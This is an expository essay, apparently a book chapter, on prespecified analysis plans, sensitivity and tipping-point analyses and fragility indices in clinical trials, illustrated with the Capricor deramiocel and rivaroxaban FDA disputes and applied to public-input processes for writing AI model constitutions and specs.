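A sponsor can usually estimate its stated estimand in several defensible ways. If it chooses among them after seeing the results, it may choose the one that makes the drug look best. Prespecification means writing down the analysis before anyone can see the results, so the results cannot influence the choice.

Suppose a drug does nothing, and its maker could analyze the trial in five ways. Each has a 5 percent chance of producing a significant result by luck. If the five were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

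$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

The five analyses use the same patients, so their results overlap and the real figure is lower than 23 percent, but it is above 5 percent unless the five always agree. The p value is still wrong if the company's statisticians look at the data, sincerely decide which method suits the data best, and run only that one, because different data would have led them to a different method.

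### From protocol to unblinding

Before a trial starts, the investigators write a protocol, which sets out the objective, who can take part, the treatments, the outcomes and the number of patients. The statistical details go in a separate statistical analysis plan, which covers the model, the patient characteristics to adjust for and what to do about missing values. According to *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (Rao, 2026), small companies often leave these details until much later because they spend most of their time and attention on the protocol.

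Under E9(R1), the main analysis should be described in enough detail that a third party could repeat it exactly. "Change from baseline" is not detailed enough if a doctor measures a patient three times before treatment, because the baseline could be any of the three measurements or their average.

After the last patient's last visit, staff correct errors in the data and then lock the database so that nobody can alter it. The statisticians learn which patients took the drug only after the lock, in a step called unblinding. Until then the sponsor can amend the protocol or the plan, giving each new version a number and a date. The sponsor often has good reasons to do so, such as a new medicine that patients start taking halfway through. But the FDA warns in its edition of E9(R1) that changing the estimand during a trial can make the trial less credible, and it expects the sponsor to record such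 a change as a protocol amendment.

Sponsors may also run unplanned analyses. In the trial report, they should label each analysis as prespecified, introduced while the trial was still blinded, or done after the fact ("post hoc"). Readers can then give the late ones less weight.

### Evidence that prespecification changes results

The best-known evidence comes from heart trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 percent). ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where investigators declare their main outcome in advance, opened in 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin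 suggest that registration contributed to the decline.

Registration may well have caused the fall in positive results, but a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the cause. No trial published before the registry opened could have registered there, so the registered trials are almost exactly the later ones. Ordinary heart care also improved over those years, which left less for a new treatment to add, and researchers may have tested their most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations and found that the share of trials with a placebo had not changed and that industry funding made no difference to the results. The fall is so steep that registration probably explains some of it, but nobody can tell from these data how much.

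The COMPare project (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by comparing each trial's published report with its own plan. It checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals. On average, the articles correctly reported 76 percent of the prespecified primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and each added about five outcomes without declaring them as new. The team sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. So investigators often depart from their plans without telling readers, even in leading journals. COMPare did not measure how often this changed a trial's conclusion.

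### Deramiocel

A recent dispute between Capricor and the FDA is a useful example because the FDA published the trial result under each version of the analysis plan. Capricor makes deramiocel, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, from cells taken from donated hearts. Duchenne is an inherited disease that weakens boys' muscles and eventually their hearts. In the HOPE-3 trial, Capricor randomly assigned 106 boys and young men to deramiocel or placebo for 12 months. The main endpoint was the change in a score for arm and hand function.

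In a briefing document for its outside advisers, FDA (2026) describes how Capricor's analysis plan changed. An outside statistics firm wrote version 1.1 in July 2022, about four weeks after the first patient's first visit. The last patient finished the blinded year in June 2025. Capricor wrote version 2.0 itself that September and version 3.0 on November 24, one day before it unblinded the data. Under Capricor's own rules for blinding, the outside firm should have written the plan. By version 3.0, the main endpoint was the percentage change in the score instead of the change in points, and the baseline was an average over several visits instead of a single score.

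Capricor had also adopted new rules for certain events, which affected two patients, both on placebo. One had left after a life-threatening allergic reaction to his first infusion. For each later visit, Capricor gave him the worst score of any patient at that visit. The other had improved, but Capricor attributed this to a prohibited medication and discarded his scores from month 6 onwards. Both changes made the placebo arm look worse. Three patients on deramiocel also dropped out, but their recorded reason was "withdrawal of consent", and Capricor assumed that they had done as well as those who stayed.

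The FDA calculated the p value for the main endpoint with and without the special treatment of these two patients:

| Version | Date | Endpoint | Without special treatment | With special treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | July 2022 | Change in points | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 2.0 | September 2025 | Percentage change | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 3.0 | November 2025 | Percentage change | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| Capricor's trial report | February 2026 | Percentage change | not given | 0.029 |

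The FDA objected at length to the percentage endpoint, but switching to it hardly changed the p value. The special handling of two of the 105 patients changed it much more, but did not make the result significant under the original plan. The result became significant only when Capricor combined that handling with the other changes in version 3.0. The final drop in the p value, to 0.029, came from an extra term in the model that Capricor should have left out under its own criteria.

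The results for the heart, measured as the share of blood its main chamber pumps out with each beat, changed even more. Under version 1.1 the two arms were almost identical, with a p value of 0.97. In version 3.0 Capricor ranked the patients by their change and compared the ranks, which required a scan at both the start and the end. This excluded 23 of the 106 patients, six more than the original method. One of those six was a placebo patient whose result rose by almost 10 percentage points at month 6, and three were deramiocel patients whose results fell by about 5, 5 and 15 points. The p value in Capricor's trial report was 0.041. Capricor said it used ranks because of an earlier trial, but that trial ended in March 2020, more than two years before HOPE-3 began.

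AJMC (2026) reports that Capricor argued version 3.0 of its analysis plan should govern because it had finished that version before unblinding. Under the E9(R1) labels, the analysis would then count as "introduced while the trial was still blinded". The FDA called it post hoc, partly because people could have guessed who was on the drug. Allergic-type reactions occurred in 22 of 53 patients on deramiocel and 8 of 52 on placebo. After the blinded year, all patients could take deramiocel, and 11 from the placebo arm then had such a reaction for the first time, which strongly suggested they had been on placebo before. The FDA did not have to show that anyone had used these hints. It considers a plan safe only if the sponsor finishes it before the study ends as well as before unblinding.

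The FDA was hard on Capricor in going back to version 1.1 of the plan, because this discarded an early change along with the late ones. The rule giving the worst score to patients who leave because of side effects was already in version 1.7, from December 2023, which the outside firm wrote and Capricor sent to the FDA a year and a half before the trial's last visit. (The FDA also added a term to the version 1.1 model, because Capricor had since moved production to a new factory.) Rao calls the return to version 1.1 "draconian" for such a rare and devastating disease, and notes Capricor's complaint that the FDA had received versions of the plan without objecting. But the rule that removed the other patient's scores first appeared in version 3.0, which the FDA did not see before Capricor applied for approval.

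On July 29, 2026, the advisers voted 9 to 3 that Capricor had not provided substantial evidence that deramiocel works for heart disease in these patients. The FDA rejected deramiocel in November and accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", including breaking the blinding rules and changing the analysis plan after the fact (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). Capricor stands by its data and maintains that the trial met its main goal (范, 2026, *裘馨氏症細胞療法 FDA拒准上市*).

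Deramiocel may still work. Under version 1.1, the estimated benefit was 0.66 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.45 to 1.77, which includes the 1.5 points Capricor designed the trial to detect. But the company had to demonstrate a benefit, and it could do so only with an analysis it chose the day before unblinding.

### When the AI researchers made their choices

The choices in the two AI projects are harder to date, because the researchers give few dates for what they did. Huang and colleagues clearly made several choices before the 2023 public vote, including the screening question and the starter statements, which they decided on using pilots. Learning from a small study before running the main one is good practice in drug trials too.

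The researchers also set the moderation criteria ahead of time, based on existing guidelines for Polis. However, a third party could not have repeated the moderation exactly. For example, the researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" under the irrelevance criterion, because a constitution can't give a model a way to report anything. That is a sensible reading, but another moderator might have kept the statement as evidence of how people want a chatbot to behave.

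Huang and colleagues say they selected, merged and reworded the statements after the vote, and they don't mention committing to the cut-off earlier. By their account, these choices were post hoc. The researchers could have fixed the cut-off in advance by counting the 95 ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and writing that number down before anyone voted.

A fixed number would still have left some discretion, because two people split the public's statements into separate ideas by hand. Counting "thoughtful and truthful answers" as one idea instead of two would make room for another idea from further down the list. The two people worked independently before settling their differences, and nothing suggests that they split statements with a particular outcome in mind. But readers have to trust that they didn't, much as the FDA would have had to trust Capricor.

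Merging and rewording had to wait until participants had written their statements. They did not have to wait until the researchers knew the scores.

OpenAI researchers chose the prompts and possible responses before the survey, but could only write proposals for the Model Spec afterward. They concentrated on the largest gaps between the public's rankings and those of the Model Spec Ranker. They tried two methods for the automated loop, giving the model either large batches of conversations or one conversation at a time. The two methods produced many of the same proposals, which is mildly reassuring.

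The way OpenAI selected proposals is more of a problem, because the automated loop appears to have tested them on the same rankings that had suggested them. Some of the improvement in agreement could therefore come from quirks of these prompts and people. A drug company that finds a promising pattern in one trial has to test it on new patients. OpenAI could have done something similar by setting aside a random fifth of the prompts and checking the finished proposals on those.

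OpenAI staff knew what the public wanted when they decided which proposals to accept, and the researchers kept revising the proposals during the internal review. OpenAI's reasons for rejecting proposals are sensible enough, but a company that gives its reasons only afterwards can probably find one for any proposal it dislikes. The process would be more convincing if OpenAI published the permitted grounds for rejection, and a list of the rules that aren't open to change, before the survey.

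### Hiding the votes from the people who set the rules

Seeing which statements a rule would let in could sway the analysts of a public vote, even though the vote has no treatment groups to hide. To prevent this, somebody could hide from the analysts which votes belong to which statement.

For example, an assistant could replace the text of each statement with a random number and give the analysts the full table of votes. The analysts would see the real range of scores and could compare the results of using two opinion groups or three, or a cut-off of 0.70 or 0.75. They would not know whether a statement that scored 0.72 was about free speech or politeness. Once they had written their rules as code and dated the file, the assistant would restore the text and run the code.

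If the assistant shuffles the labels, the opinion groups stay intact and the analysts can still choose how many groups to use. Shuffling the votes on each statement among the people who cast them would preserve the overall agreement rates but destroy the groups, which exist only because the same people tend to agree on many statements.

Merging duplicate statements requires reading them, so other people would have to do it, seeing the text but not the votes. They could also reword the statements and split them into separate ideas. Nobody would then see both the text and the votes until all the rules were final.

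This blinding could fail much as Capricor's may have. Participants could vote on the researchers' starter statements from the beginning, so those would probably have the most votes, and an analyst could recognize them by their vote counts. An analyst might also guess that a statement with 96 percent agreement was something uncontroversial. The first problem is easy to fix by setting the rules on a random sample with the same number of votes for every statement. The second is harder to fix, but guessing a few popular statements wouldn't help the analyst much with the ones near the cut-off.

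OpenAI's review could use a simpler version, in which staff judge whether each proposal is safe and feasible before they learn how many participants supported it.

### Judgment after the fact

One objection to fixing the analysis in advance is that a team that asks open-ended questions can't plan for every answer. No plan could have anticipated everything the 2023 participants wrote, and a team that never departed from its plan would sometimes produce a worse constitution than one that used its judgment.

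If an unforeseen event occurs during a drug trial, ICH lets the sponsor decide how to handle it, but the sponsor should explain the choice and its effect on what the trial is estimating. The sponsor can also add analyses that nobody thought of until afterwards, as long as it labels them as such.

The same labels would work for a public constitution. Each principle could be labelled as included under the fixed rules, reworded before anyone saw the scores, or added or changed by the researchers afterwards, with their reasons. If a statement about medical emergencies fell just below the cut-off and the researchers thought it would be irresponsible to leave it out, they could include it and label it as a late addition. Few people would mind if five of the 95 ideas depended on late decisions like this, but if 40 did, it would be misleading to call the list the public's.

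Such labels can be trusted only if the dates behind them are reliable. The FDA could reconstruct what Capricor had done because the plan had numbered, dated versions and inspectors could examine the company's records. The COMPare researchers relied on registries and published protocols. No inspector checks when an AI company chose a cut-off, but the company could post its plan on a public registry before the vote opens, at almost no cost.

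If an AI company later had to change its analysis plan, it could also run the original analysis, as Rao suggests to drug companies. Rao recommends doing this privately, to prepare for questions from the FDA, but an AI company could publish the lists of principles that both analyses produce.

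## Changing one assumption at a time

An analysis fixed in advance may still depend on a wrong assumption, so E9(R1) also recommends sensitivity analyses.

### The same question under a different assumption

Under the FDA edition of the guideline, an extra analysis counts as a sensitivity analysis only if it estimates the same quantity as the main one. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 patients on a drug stopped taking it. Suppose the sponsor wants the effect of putting patients on the drug whether or not they keep taking it, but the investigators never measured those 20 again. The statisticians have to make an assumption about the missing scores in the main analysis, and they change that assumption in a sensitivity analysis. If they instead estimate what the effect would have been had nobody stopped, they are estimating a different quantity. E9(R1) calls this a supplementary analysis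 and gives it less weight.

The distinction matters most when two analyses disagree. If the sponsor changes one assumption and the drug's benefit disappears, the evidence was weaker than it looked. If the two analyses answer different questions, both may be right, as with the effects of 4.4 and 6 points in the earlier example. Agreement can also mislead. The 1998 guideline treated a match between an analysis of all patients and an analysis of only those who had followed the protocol as reassuring. E9(R1) gives such agreement less weight, because patients who follow the protocol on the drug may be quite different from those who follow it on placebo.

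Sponsors should also change assumptions one at a time. If a statistician changes the model, the baseline and the handling of missing values together, and the benefit disappears, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Whether a trial also needs combined changes depends on the case.

It also helps to separate the assumptions the data can test from those they can't. Statisticians can check whether the scores follow the pattern their model assumes, but not how patients would have scored at visits they missed. The FDA expects more extensive sensitivity analysis when an estimate depends on many or strong assumptions. If the sponsor can't explore those assumptions properly, the agency may not accept that combination of question and method.

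### Finding the tipping point

The usual tool for missing data is a tipping-point analysis. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each arm and, at that size, needs a difference of more than 2 points between the arms for statistical significance. It loses touch with 20 patients in the drug arm. The other 80 improve by 8 points on average, and the placebo arm improves by 4. If the lost patients would also have improved by 8, the drug's effect is 4 points.

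The statistician now assumes that the lost patients did worse than the others by some amount, δ (delta). They make up a fifth of the arm, so the effect becomes

$$4 - 0.2\,\delta$$

She raises δ in steps and repeats the test each time. At δ = 5 the effect is 3 points, which is still significant. At δ = 10 it is 2 points and no longer significant, so the tipping point is 10. (In practice she would also fill in the missing scores many times with random variation, which widens the margin of error.)

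She then needs medical knowledge to judge whether a δ of 10 is plausible. It would mean the lost patients got 2 points worse while patients on placebo got 4 points better. That could happen with a toxic drug but otherwise seems unlikely, so the result looks robust.

If the 80 remaining patients had improved by only 6.5 points, the effect and the tipping point would both be 2.5 points. At that tipping point, the lost patients would have improved by 4 points, the same as the placebo arm. People who stopped taking a drug could plausibly have got no benefit from it, so this result would not be robust, even though the trial lost no more patients than before.

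Patients on placebo drop out as well. If each arm loses 20 patients, the effect depends only on the difference between the two deltas:

$$4 - 0.2\,(\delta_{\text{drug}} - \delta_{\text{placebo}})$$

Even if all the missing patients did very badly, the result would not change as long as they did equally badly in both arms. Regulators have therefore recommended that sponsors vary both deltas, according to the American Statistical Association's *Strategies to Assess the Impact of Informative Missingness in Regulatory Submissions* (2026), the program for a conference session. The program adds that sponsors and the FDA often disagree about which scenarios matter, and even about which assumption to start from.

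When the outcome is an event such as a heart attack, statisticians can turn missing patients into events a few at a time. Norris and Carron, in *Tipping Point Analyses*, describe a trial with 125 patients on a drug and 60 on placebo, in which 14 and 15 patients left the count before having the event. At the FDA's request, the statisticians added one of these patients from each arm as an event, retested, and carried on until they ran out. The result stayed significant throughout. Adding to both arms together is a rather gentle test, since the changes partly cancel. But Norris and Carron also tried 210 combinations of different numbers from each arm, and the highest p value was 0.005. (The patients had in fact died of other causes, which E9(R1) would now treat as an intercurrent event and not as missing data.)

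Other results are easily overturned. *Tipping Point Analysis* (Dinerstein, 2018) describes the IMPROVE-IT trial, which tested whether adding the cholesterol drug ezetimibe to a statin prevented heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The published difference was 2 percentage points, but about 35 percent of participants had left early. The researchers assumed that 6.6 percent of the missing participants had had one of these events. The FDA's experts thought this was too low and used 13.5 percent, the rate that investigators had observed in the trial's first year. The difference was then no longer significant, and the agency refused to expand the drug's approval. The tipping point lay between the two figures, and the FDA's was better supported because it came from the trial's data.

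### Rivaroxaban

Rivaroxaban is a blood thinner that Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen sells in the United States as Xarelto. In the ATLAS ACS 2-TIMI 51 trial, investigators tested it on more than 15,000 people who had recently had an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a related emergency called unstable angina). Patients took one of two doses or a placebo on top of standard anti-clotting treatment. The endpoint was a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease. The Hospitalist's *FDA panel rejects rivaroxaban again for acute coronary syndrome* reports that patients on the lower dose, the one Janssen wanted to sell for this use, had a 15 percent lower risk than those on placebo (p = 0.039).

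MDedge's *Rivaroxaban's ACS Claim Faces Data Quality Hurdle* reports that 2,402 patients (15.5 percent) left the study early, 1,294 of them by withdrawing consent, and that the survival status of more than 1,000 patients was still unknown at the end. Janssen reached only 183 of the 1,294 who withdrew consent, according to *Missing Data Lead FDA Panel to Vote Against Rivaroxaban for ACS* (2012). Reviewers for NICE, which decides which treatments England's health service should pay for, used a much lower figure of 495 patients with unknown status, but still thought the missing patients could have biased the result by an unknown amount.

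The FDA's reviewers disagreed about how much this mattered. NEJM's *Rivaroxaban for ACS Gets Positive FDA Review* (2012) reported that Karen Hicks was satisfied with Janssen's efforts to trace patients and recommended approval, which the agency's statistical review also supported. Thomas Marciniak, the medical team leader, objected that follow-up was incomplete for about 12 percent of patients, while the share of patients who had an event differed by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points between the arms.

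Marciniak's comparison doesn't show how differently the missing patients would have had to fare to change the result. By a rough calculation, a difference of 1 to 1.5 points would have disappeared only if the 12 percent with incomplete follow-up had an event rate some 8 to 12 points higher on the drug than the main analysis assumed, with no such increase on placebo. That seems a lot, but the p value of 0.039 is close to the limit for significance. If the margin of error had stayed the same, a reduction in risk of about 14.3 percent instead of 15 would have missed significance, and an increase of roughly half a point among the missing patients would have been enough to cause that.

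An increase of that size is easy to imagine. Sanjay Kaul, a cardiologist on the FDA's advisory committee, pointed out in CardioExchange's *Missing Data And The ATLAS ACS 2-TIMI 51 Trial* (2013) that patients who left the trial because rivaroxaban made them bleed might also have been at high risk of clots. If they later had heart attacks that nobody counted, the drug would look better than it was. The bias could have gone the other way. The statistician Scott Emerson told the committee that, for all he knew, the missing patients on the drug were cured and trekking in the Himalayas while those on placebo had gone home to die.

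There are two conflicting accounts of the formal tipping-point analyses. According to the American Statistical Association program, FDA reviewers found that a departure from the main assumption about missing patients reversed the significance of the result. The program doesn't give the size of the departure, which matters because a large enough one will overturn most results with this much missing data. Emerson also said at the meeting that he would not be surprised if the data failed "a proper sensitivity analysis", which suggests that he didn't think he had seen one. A published case study, *The treatment of missing data in a large cardiovascular clinical outcomes study*, describes analyses that assumed a higher risk for patients who had left the treatment groups, and concludes that the trial's findings were robust. The rough calculation above makes that hard to accept for the lower dose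 alone, though a comparison that pooled both doses may have had a larger margin.

Part of the dispute was about which question the trial should answer, rather than the assumptions. The FDA had suggested following every patient to the end of the trial, but the company used a "modified intention-to-treat analysis" with a 30-day limit. Steven Nissen, another cardiologist on the committee, thought this had biased the trial in a way nobody could fix. In the terms of E9(R1), published seven years later, the company and the agency had different estimands, and no sensitivity analysis aimed at the company's estimand could have resolved that difference.

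The committee voted 6 to 4 against approval on May 23, 2012, with one abstention, according to NEJM's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Against ACS Indication for Rivaroxaban* (2012). The FDA refused approval that June and again in March 2013. Janssen then tried to trace the missing patients. Committee members called the effort "heroic", but it added little to the main result and slightly weakened the result for deaths, according to Citeline's *Recapturing Missing Vital Status Not Enough To Rescue Xarelto ACS Claim*. In January 2014 the committee voted 10 to 0 against approval, again with one abstention, and the FDA refused a third time the next month.

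Missing data was only one of the reasons. The committee also worried about bleeding and wanted a lower p value from a company relying on a single trial. Kaul found it odd that the lower dose reduced deaths but not heart attacks, while the higher dose reduced heart attacks but not deaths. European regulators had approved the drug for these patients in May 2013. The reviewers for NICE noted that the regulators' assessment report did not discuss the possible bias from missing patients in detail.

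### Missing votes in the 2023 process

The 2023 public vote had far more missing data than any of these trials. With 1,002 participants and 275 statements, there were 275,550 possible votes, and participants cast at most about 14 percent of them.

Early voters never saw the statements added later, so the published scores depend on the assumption that people who didn't vote on a statement would have agreed with it as often as those who did. The missing votes would have been harmless if the researchers had shown each participant a random selection of the statements, because the people who voted on each statement would then have been representative of those who didn't.

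A tipping-point analysis can test this in the same way as for a drug. Suppose that 88 percent of one opinion group and 86 percent of the other agree with a statement. Its group-aware consensus is 0.88 × 0.86, or 0.757, comfortably above the effective cut-off of 0.723. Now suppose that in both groups, the people who didn't vote on it would have agreed less often by δ. They are about 86 percent of each group, so the score becomes

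$$(0.88 - 0.86\,\delta) \times (0.86 - 0.86\,\delta)$$

The 0.86 in front of each δ is the share of missing votes, which happens to equal the second group's agreement rate. The score reaches 0.723 when δ is about 0.023. If the people who didn't vote on the statement would have agreed 2.3 percentage points less often, the statement would have fallen below the cut-off.

For higher-scoring statements, δ has to be much larger. These figures assume equal agreement in both groups and the same share of missing votes:

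| Score | Agreement in each group | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 85.4% | 0.5 points |
| 0.75 | 86.6% | 1.8 points |
| 0.80 | 89.4% | 5.1 points |
| 0.90 | 94.9% | 11.4 points |
| 0.96 | 98.0% | 15.0 points |

The highest score in the real vote was 0.96, and missing votes are very unlikely to have carried that statement over the cut-off. They are more likely to have done so for the statements that scored near 0.73. Printing a column like the last one next to the public constitution would show readers which principles had solid support and which only just got in.

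Researchers could get some idea of whether a 2.3-point gap is plausible from the 21 starter statements, which participants could see from the beginning. If late arrivals' rate of agreement with these statements was 5 points lower than early arrivals', a 2.3-point gap on other statements would be easy to believe. It would be harder to believe if the two groups voted alike.

Chance is a bigger problem for a borderline statement. With about 139 voters split evenly between two groups, each agreement rate has a standard error of about 4 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the score of 0.757 runs from roughly 0.66 to 0.85. So the statement might have failed with another sample of the same size, even if every assumption was correct. Drug companies routinely report a confidence interval and then add a sensitivity analysis.

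However, the cut-off was simply the score at which Huang and colleagues reached 95 ideas. If the missing voters would have agreed 2.3 points less often with every statement, all the scores would have fallen, but their order, and therefore the list, would have stayed much the same. A statement drops out only if the missing votes would have lowered its score more than its competitors' scores. Effects cancel in the same way when a trial loses similar patients from both arms. A careful analysis would therefore give different deltas to different statements, perhaps with a larger one for those submitted late.

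The people whom the researchers screened out are a separate source of error. If the estimand covers all American adults, it includes the roughly two in five who were too unfamiliar with AI to take part. The example statement would fall below 0.723 if these adults agreed with it about 4.7 percentage points less often than the rest. The researchers should vary this assumption separately because it bears on a different remedy. A better introduction to AI would address this error, while more votes per statement would address the other source of error.

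### The number of groups and the cut-off

A score of 0.723 means about 85 percent agreement in each of two groups. If the clustering algorithm had found three groups, each with 85 percent agreement, the score would have been 0.85³, or about 0.61, and the statement would have failed a fixed cut-off of 0.723. To pass, it would have needed about 90 percent agreement in each of three groups, or 92 percent in each of four.

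Adding a group lowers every score, and taking the top 95 ideas reduces that problem here too. But adding a group can also change the order of the statements. Suppose statement X has 88 and 86 percent agreement in the two groups and statement Y has 87 and 86, so X leads by 0.757 to 0.748. If the algorithm then splits the second group into two equal halves, both halves might agree with Y at 86 percent, while one agrees with X at 98 percent and the other at 74. Y would then lead by 0.643 to 0.638, even though no votes changed.

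A reanalysis with three groups is hard to classify. It looks like a supplementary analysis because it estimates a different quantity. But the original two groups came from running the standard Polis procedure on the votes, not from the public's question. The method of analysis therefore partly defined the estimand, which the FDA edition of E9(R1) warns sponsors against. If the researchers fix the number of groups beforehand, a reanalysis with a different number is clearly supplementary. They can then run the clustering from different starting points, or fill in the blank votes differently, as sensitivity analyses for the same estimand.

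Unlike the other changes, moving the cut-off doesn't alter any score. It changes how the researchers use the scores, much as a regulator might demand a larger benefit from a riskier drug. It could still matter a good deal here, because the median score was 0.70. The cut-off therefore fell near the middle of the distribution, where many statements probably had similar scores. A cut-off of 0.70 would have included half of all the statements.

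Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and weighting it in training by its score, which would avoid this sharp cutoff. The missing votes in the example would then reduce the statement's weight by about 4 percent instead of removing the statement.

Changing the list of principles may not matter much to the people who use the model. The public constitution shared only about half its concepts with Anthropic's, yet the two models scored much alike on most tests, so swapping a few borderline principles might make no visible difference. Using the same random seeds for both models keeps the comparison fair but doesn't test the assumption that other seeds would give similar scores. Training each model several times with different seeds would be a proper sensitivity analysis, though an expensive one. It would be most useful for small differences, such as the gap in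 harmlessness ratings, which was only just statistically significant.

### Which model does the ranking

The 80 percent agreement with the Model Spec depends on how one model, the Model Spec Ranker, read the Spec. OpenAI leaves testing other models to future research. If the aim is to estimate how well the public's views match the Spec, the Ranker is part of the estimator. Changing the Ranker while keeping the same rankings, prompts and Spec would be almost a textbook sensitivity analysis.

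OpenAI could also check the Ranker directly. Its staff know how they meant the Spec to be read. They could not check hundreds of thousands of rankings themselves, but they could check a few hundred and count the Ranker's mistakes. Suppose the Ranker misapplied the Spec in 10 percent of comparisons between two responses. The true agreement could then be anywhere from 70 percent, if all the mistakes matched the crowd's preferences, to 90 percent, if they all went against them. Since the Ranker had earlier training on human preferences, more of its mistakes may well match the crowd's preferences than go against them.

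Two models could also have the same average agreement with the crowd, say 80 percent, but disagree with it about different things. OpenAI based its proposed revisions on the disagreements, so it would do better to compare the disagreements than the averages.

OpenAI researchers came closer to a real robustness check with CoVal. When Hitzig and colleagues scored new answers, the full set of criteria put 75 percent of the pairs in the crowd's order and the shortened set 76 percent. On the original answers the figures were lower, 61 and 58 percent, but again close to each other. (The researchers caution against comparing the two studies, because participants ranked different numbers of answers with a different spread of scores.)

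The broad conclusions also held under both versions. For example, OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, matched the criteria better than its chat models either way.

The shortened version differs from the full one in several ways at once. The researchers rewrote criteria so that all were positive, merged similar ones, dropped most of the rest, and weighted the remaining ones equally. This hardly matters here because the two versions mostly agreed, but if they had disagreed, nobody could have told which change caused the difference.

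The two versions were nearly equally accurate, but they ordered about 10 percent of the pairs differently, which is around 42 of the 420 pairs if every prompt had three pairs. Many of these were probably near-ties, since the researchers found that a small gap in scores predicted people's preferences only slightly better than chance. Hitzig and colleagues call for sensitivity analyses of the steps in which language models cleaned and combined the criteria.

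### Running every combination

The main alternative to changing one assumption at a time is multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016. The analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. For a public vote, there might be two ways to treat passes, three possible numbers of groups, two scoring formulas, three cut-off rules and three people who each merge the duplicates. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3, or 108, versions of the constitution. The company could then print the number of versions that include each principle next to it.

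A multiverse analysis can show combined effects that changing one assumption at a time would miss. In the earlier example, the statement with a score of 0.757 stays above 0.723 if the people who didn't vote on it would agree 1.2 points less often, or if the people whom the researchers screened out would agree 2.4 points less often. Either change alone is only about half of its tipping point, but together they lower the score below 0.723. In a real case, Capricor's deramiocel result became significant only through a combination of changes.

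If 80 of the 108 versions include a principle, that does not mean there is a 74 percent chance that the public wants it. The options are not equally good, and the count depends on which ones the analyst thought to list. Adding a strict fourth cut-off rule, for example, would make every borderline principle look weaker. Some versions also measure support among everyone, while others measure it only among people with an opinion, so a principle might rightly pass on one measure and fail on the other.

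A multiverse of analysis choices can also miss a weakness that all its versions share. All 108 versions above assume that people who never saw a statement would have voted on it the same way as those who did. A principle could appear in every version and still depend on that assumption. The analyst can add alternatives for the missing votes, but then has to decide which deltas are defensible before seeing how they affect the results. With a tipping-point analysis, the analyst finds the critical delta first, and readers can then judge whether it is plausible.

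The two methods work better together once the analyst has sorted the choices by what they change:

| Change | What it alters | Kind of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People who didn't vote on a statement agree less often | An assumption about missing data | Sensitivity |
| People screened out agree less often | An assumption about the population | Sensitivity |
| A different model ranks responses under the Spec | The estimator | Sensitivity |
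| Passes left out instead of counted as not agreeing | The quantity estimated | Supplementary |
| Three opinion groups instead of two | The quantity estimated | Supplementary, if the estimand specifies two |
| A higher or lower cut-off | The use made of the scores | Neither |

For a public vote, the researchers could name one estimand as primary and find the tipping point for each sensitivity assumption separately. They could then test all combinations of these assumptions within plausible limits, and repeat the analysis for any other estimand they cared about, keeping the counts for each estimand separate. An outsider could do the calculations for the 2023 process on a laptop with the published votes and code, but merging the duplicates again would take a few people some time.

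## Counting how few patients or votes would reverse a result

The fragility index is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to differ for a statistically significant result to lose significance. Statisticians find it by changing outcomes that the trial recorded, whereas in a tipping-point analysis they change their assumptions about missing data.

Much of the index's appeal is that people without statistical training can understand a statement like "The benefit would disappear if one more patient had had a heart attack." But E9(R1) does not mention the index, and no regulator appears to have based a decision on it.

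### One patient at a time

The idea goes back to 1990, but most researchers now use the method from *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile* (Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues, 2014). This method works for trials with two arms of equal size and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient had a heart attack.

The analyst takes the arm with fewer events, changes one patient in it from "no event" to "event", and recalculates the p value with Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing yes-or-no outcomes. If p is still below 0.05, the analyst changes another patient. The fragility index is the number of patients changed when p first reaches 0.05.

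Walsh and colleagues compare two imaginary trials of drugs to prevent heart attacks:

| | Small trial | Large trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in each arm | 100 | 4,000 |
| Heart attacks, drug against placebo | 1 against 9 | 200 against 250 |
| p value | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Reduction in risk (95% confidence interval) | 89% (14 to 99%) | 20% (4 to 33%) |
| Fragility index | 1 | 9 |

In the small trial, a second heart attack on the drug raises p to 0.06, so the index is 1. In the large trial, one more heart attack barely changes p, and the result stays significant until the drug arm has had 209 heart attacks in total.

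The fragility index requires a yes-or-no outcome, which many trials don't have. Capricor's deramiocel result depended on how the company handled two placebo patients in its analysis. The outcome was a score for arm and hand function, though, so there was no "event" to add.

Walsh and colleagues then calculated the index for 399 real trials published in five leading medical journals between 2004 and 2010, all of which reported a significant result in the abstract. The median index was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. Forty had an index of zero, meaning the result was not significant under Fisher's exact test even without changing any patient's outcome. Most of those forty had originally used a method that accounted for when events happened.

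One example is a trial of magnesium in 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks. Mortality was 24 percent lower with magnesium (p = 0.04), but the fragility index was 1, meaning that one more death in the magnesium group would have made the result statistically non-significant. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. Doctors might have been slower to believe the first trial if they had known its fragility index. But a p value of 0.04 was already a reason for caution, and one example can't show that the index predicts which results later trials will contradict.

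Of the 306 trials that clearly reported how many patients they had lost track of, 162 (53 percent) had lost more patients than their fragility index, so the missing patients could in principle have reversed those results.

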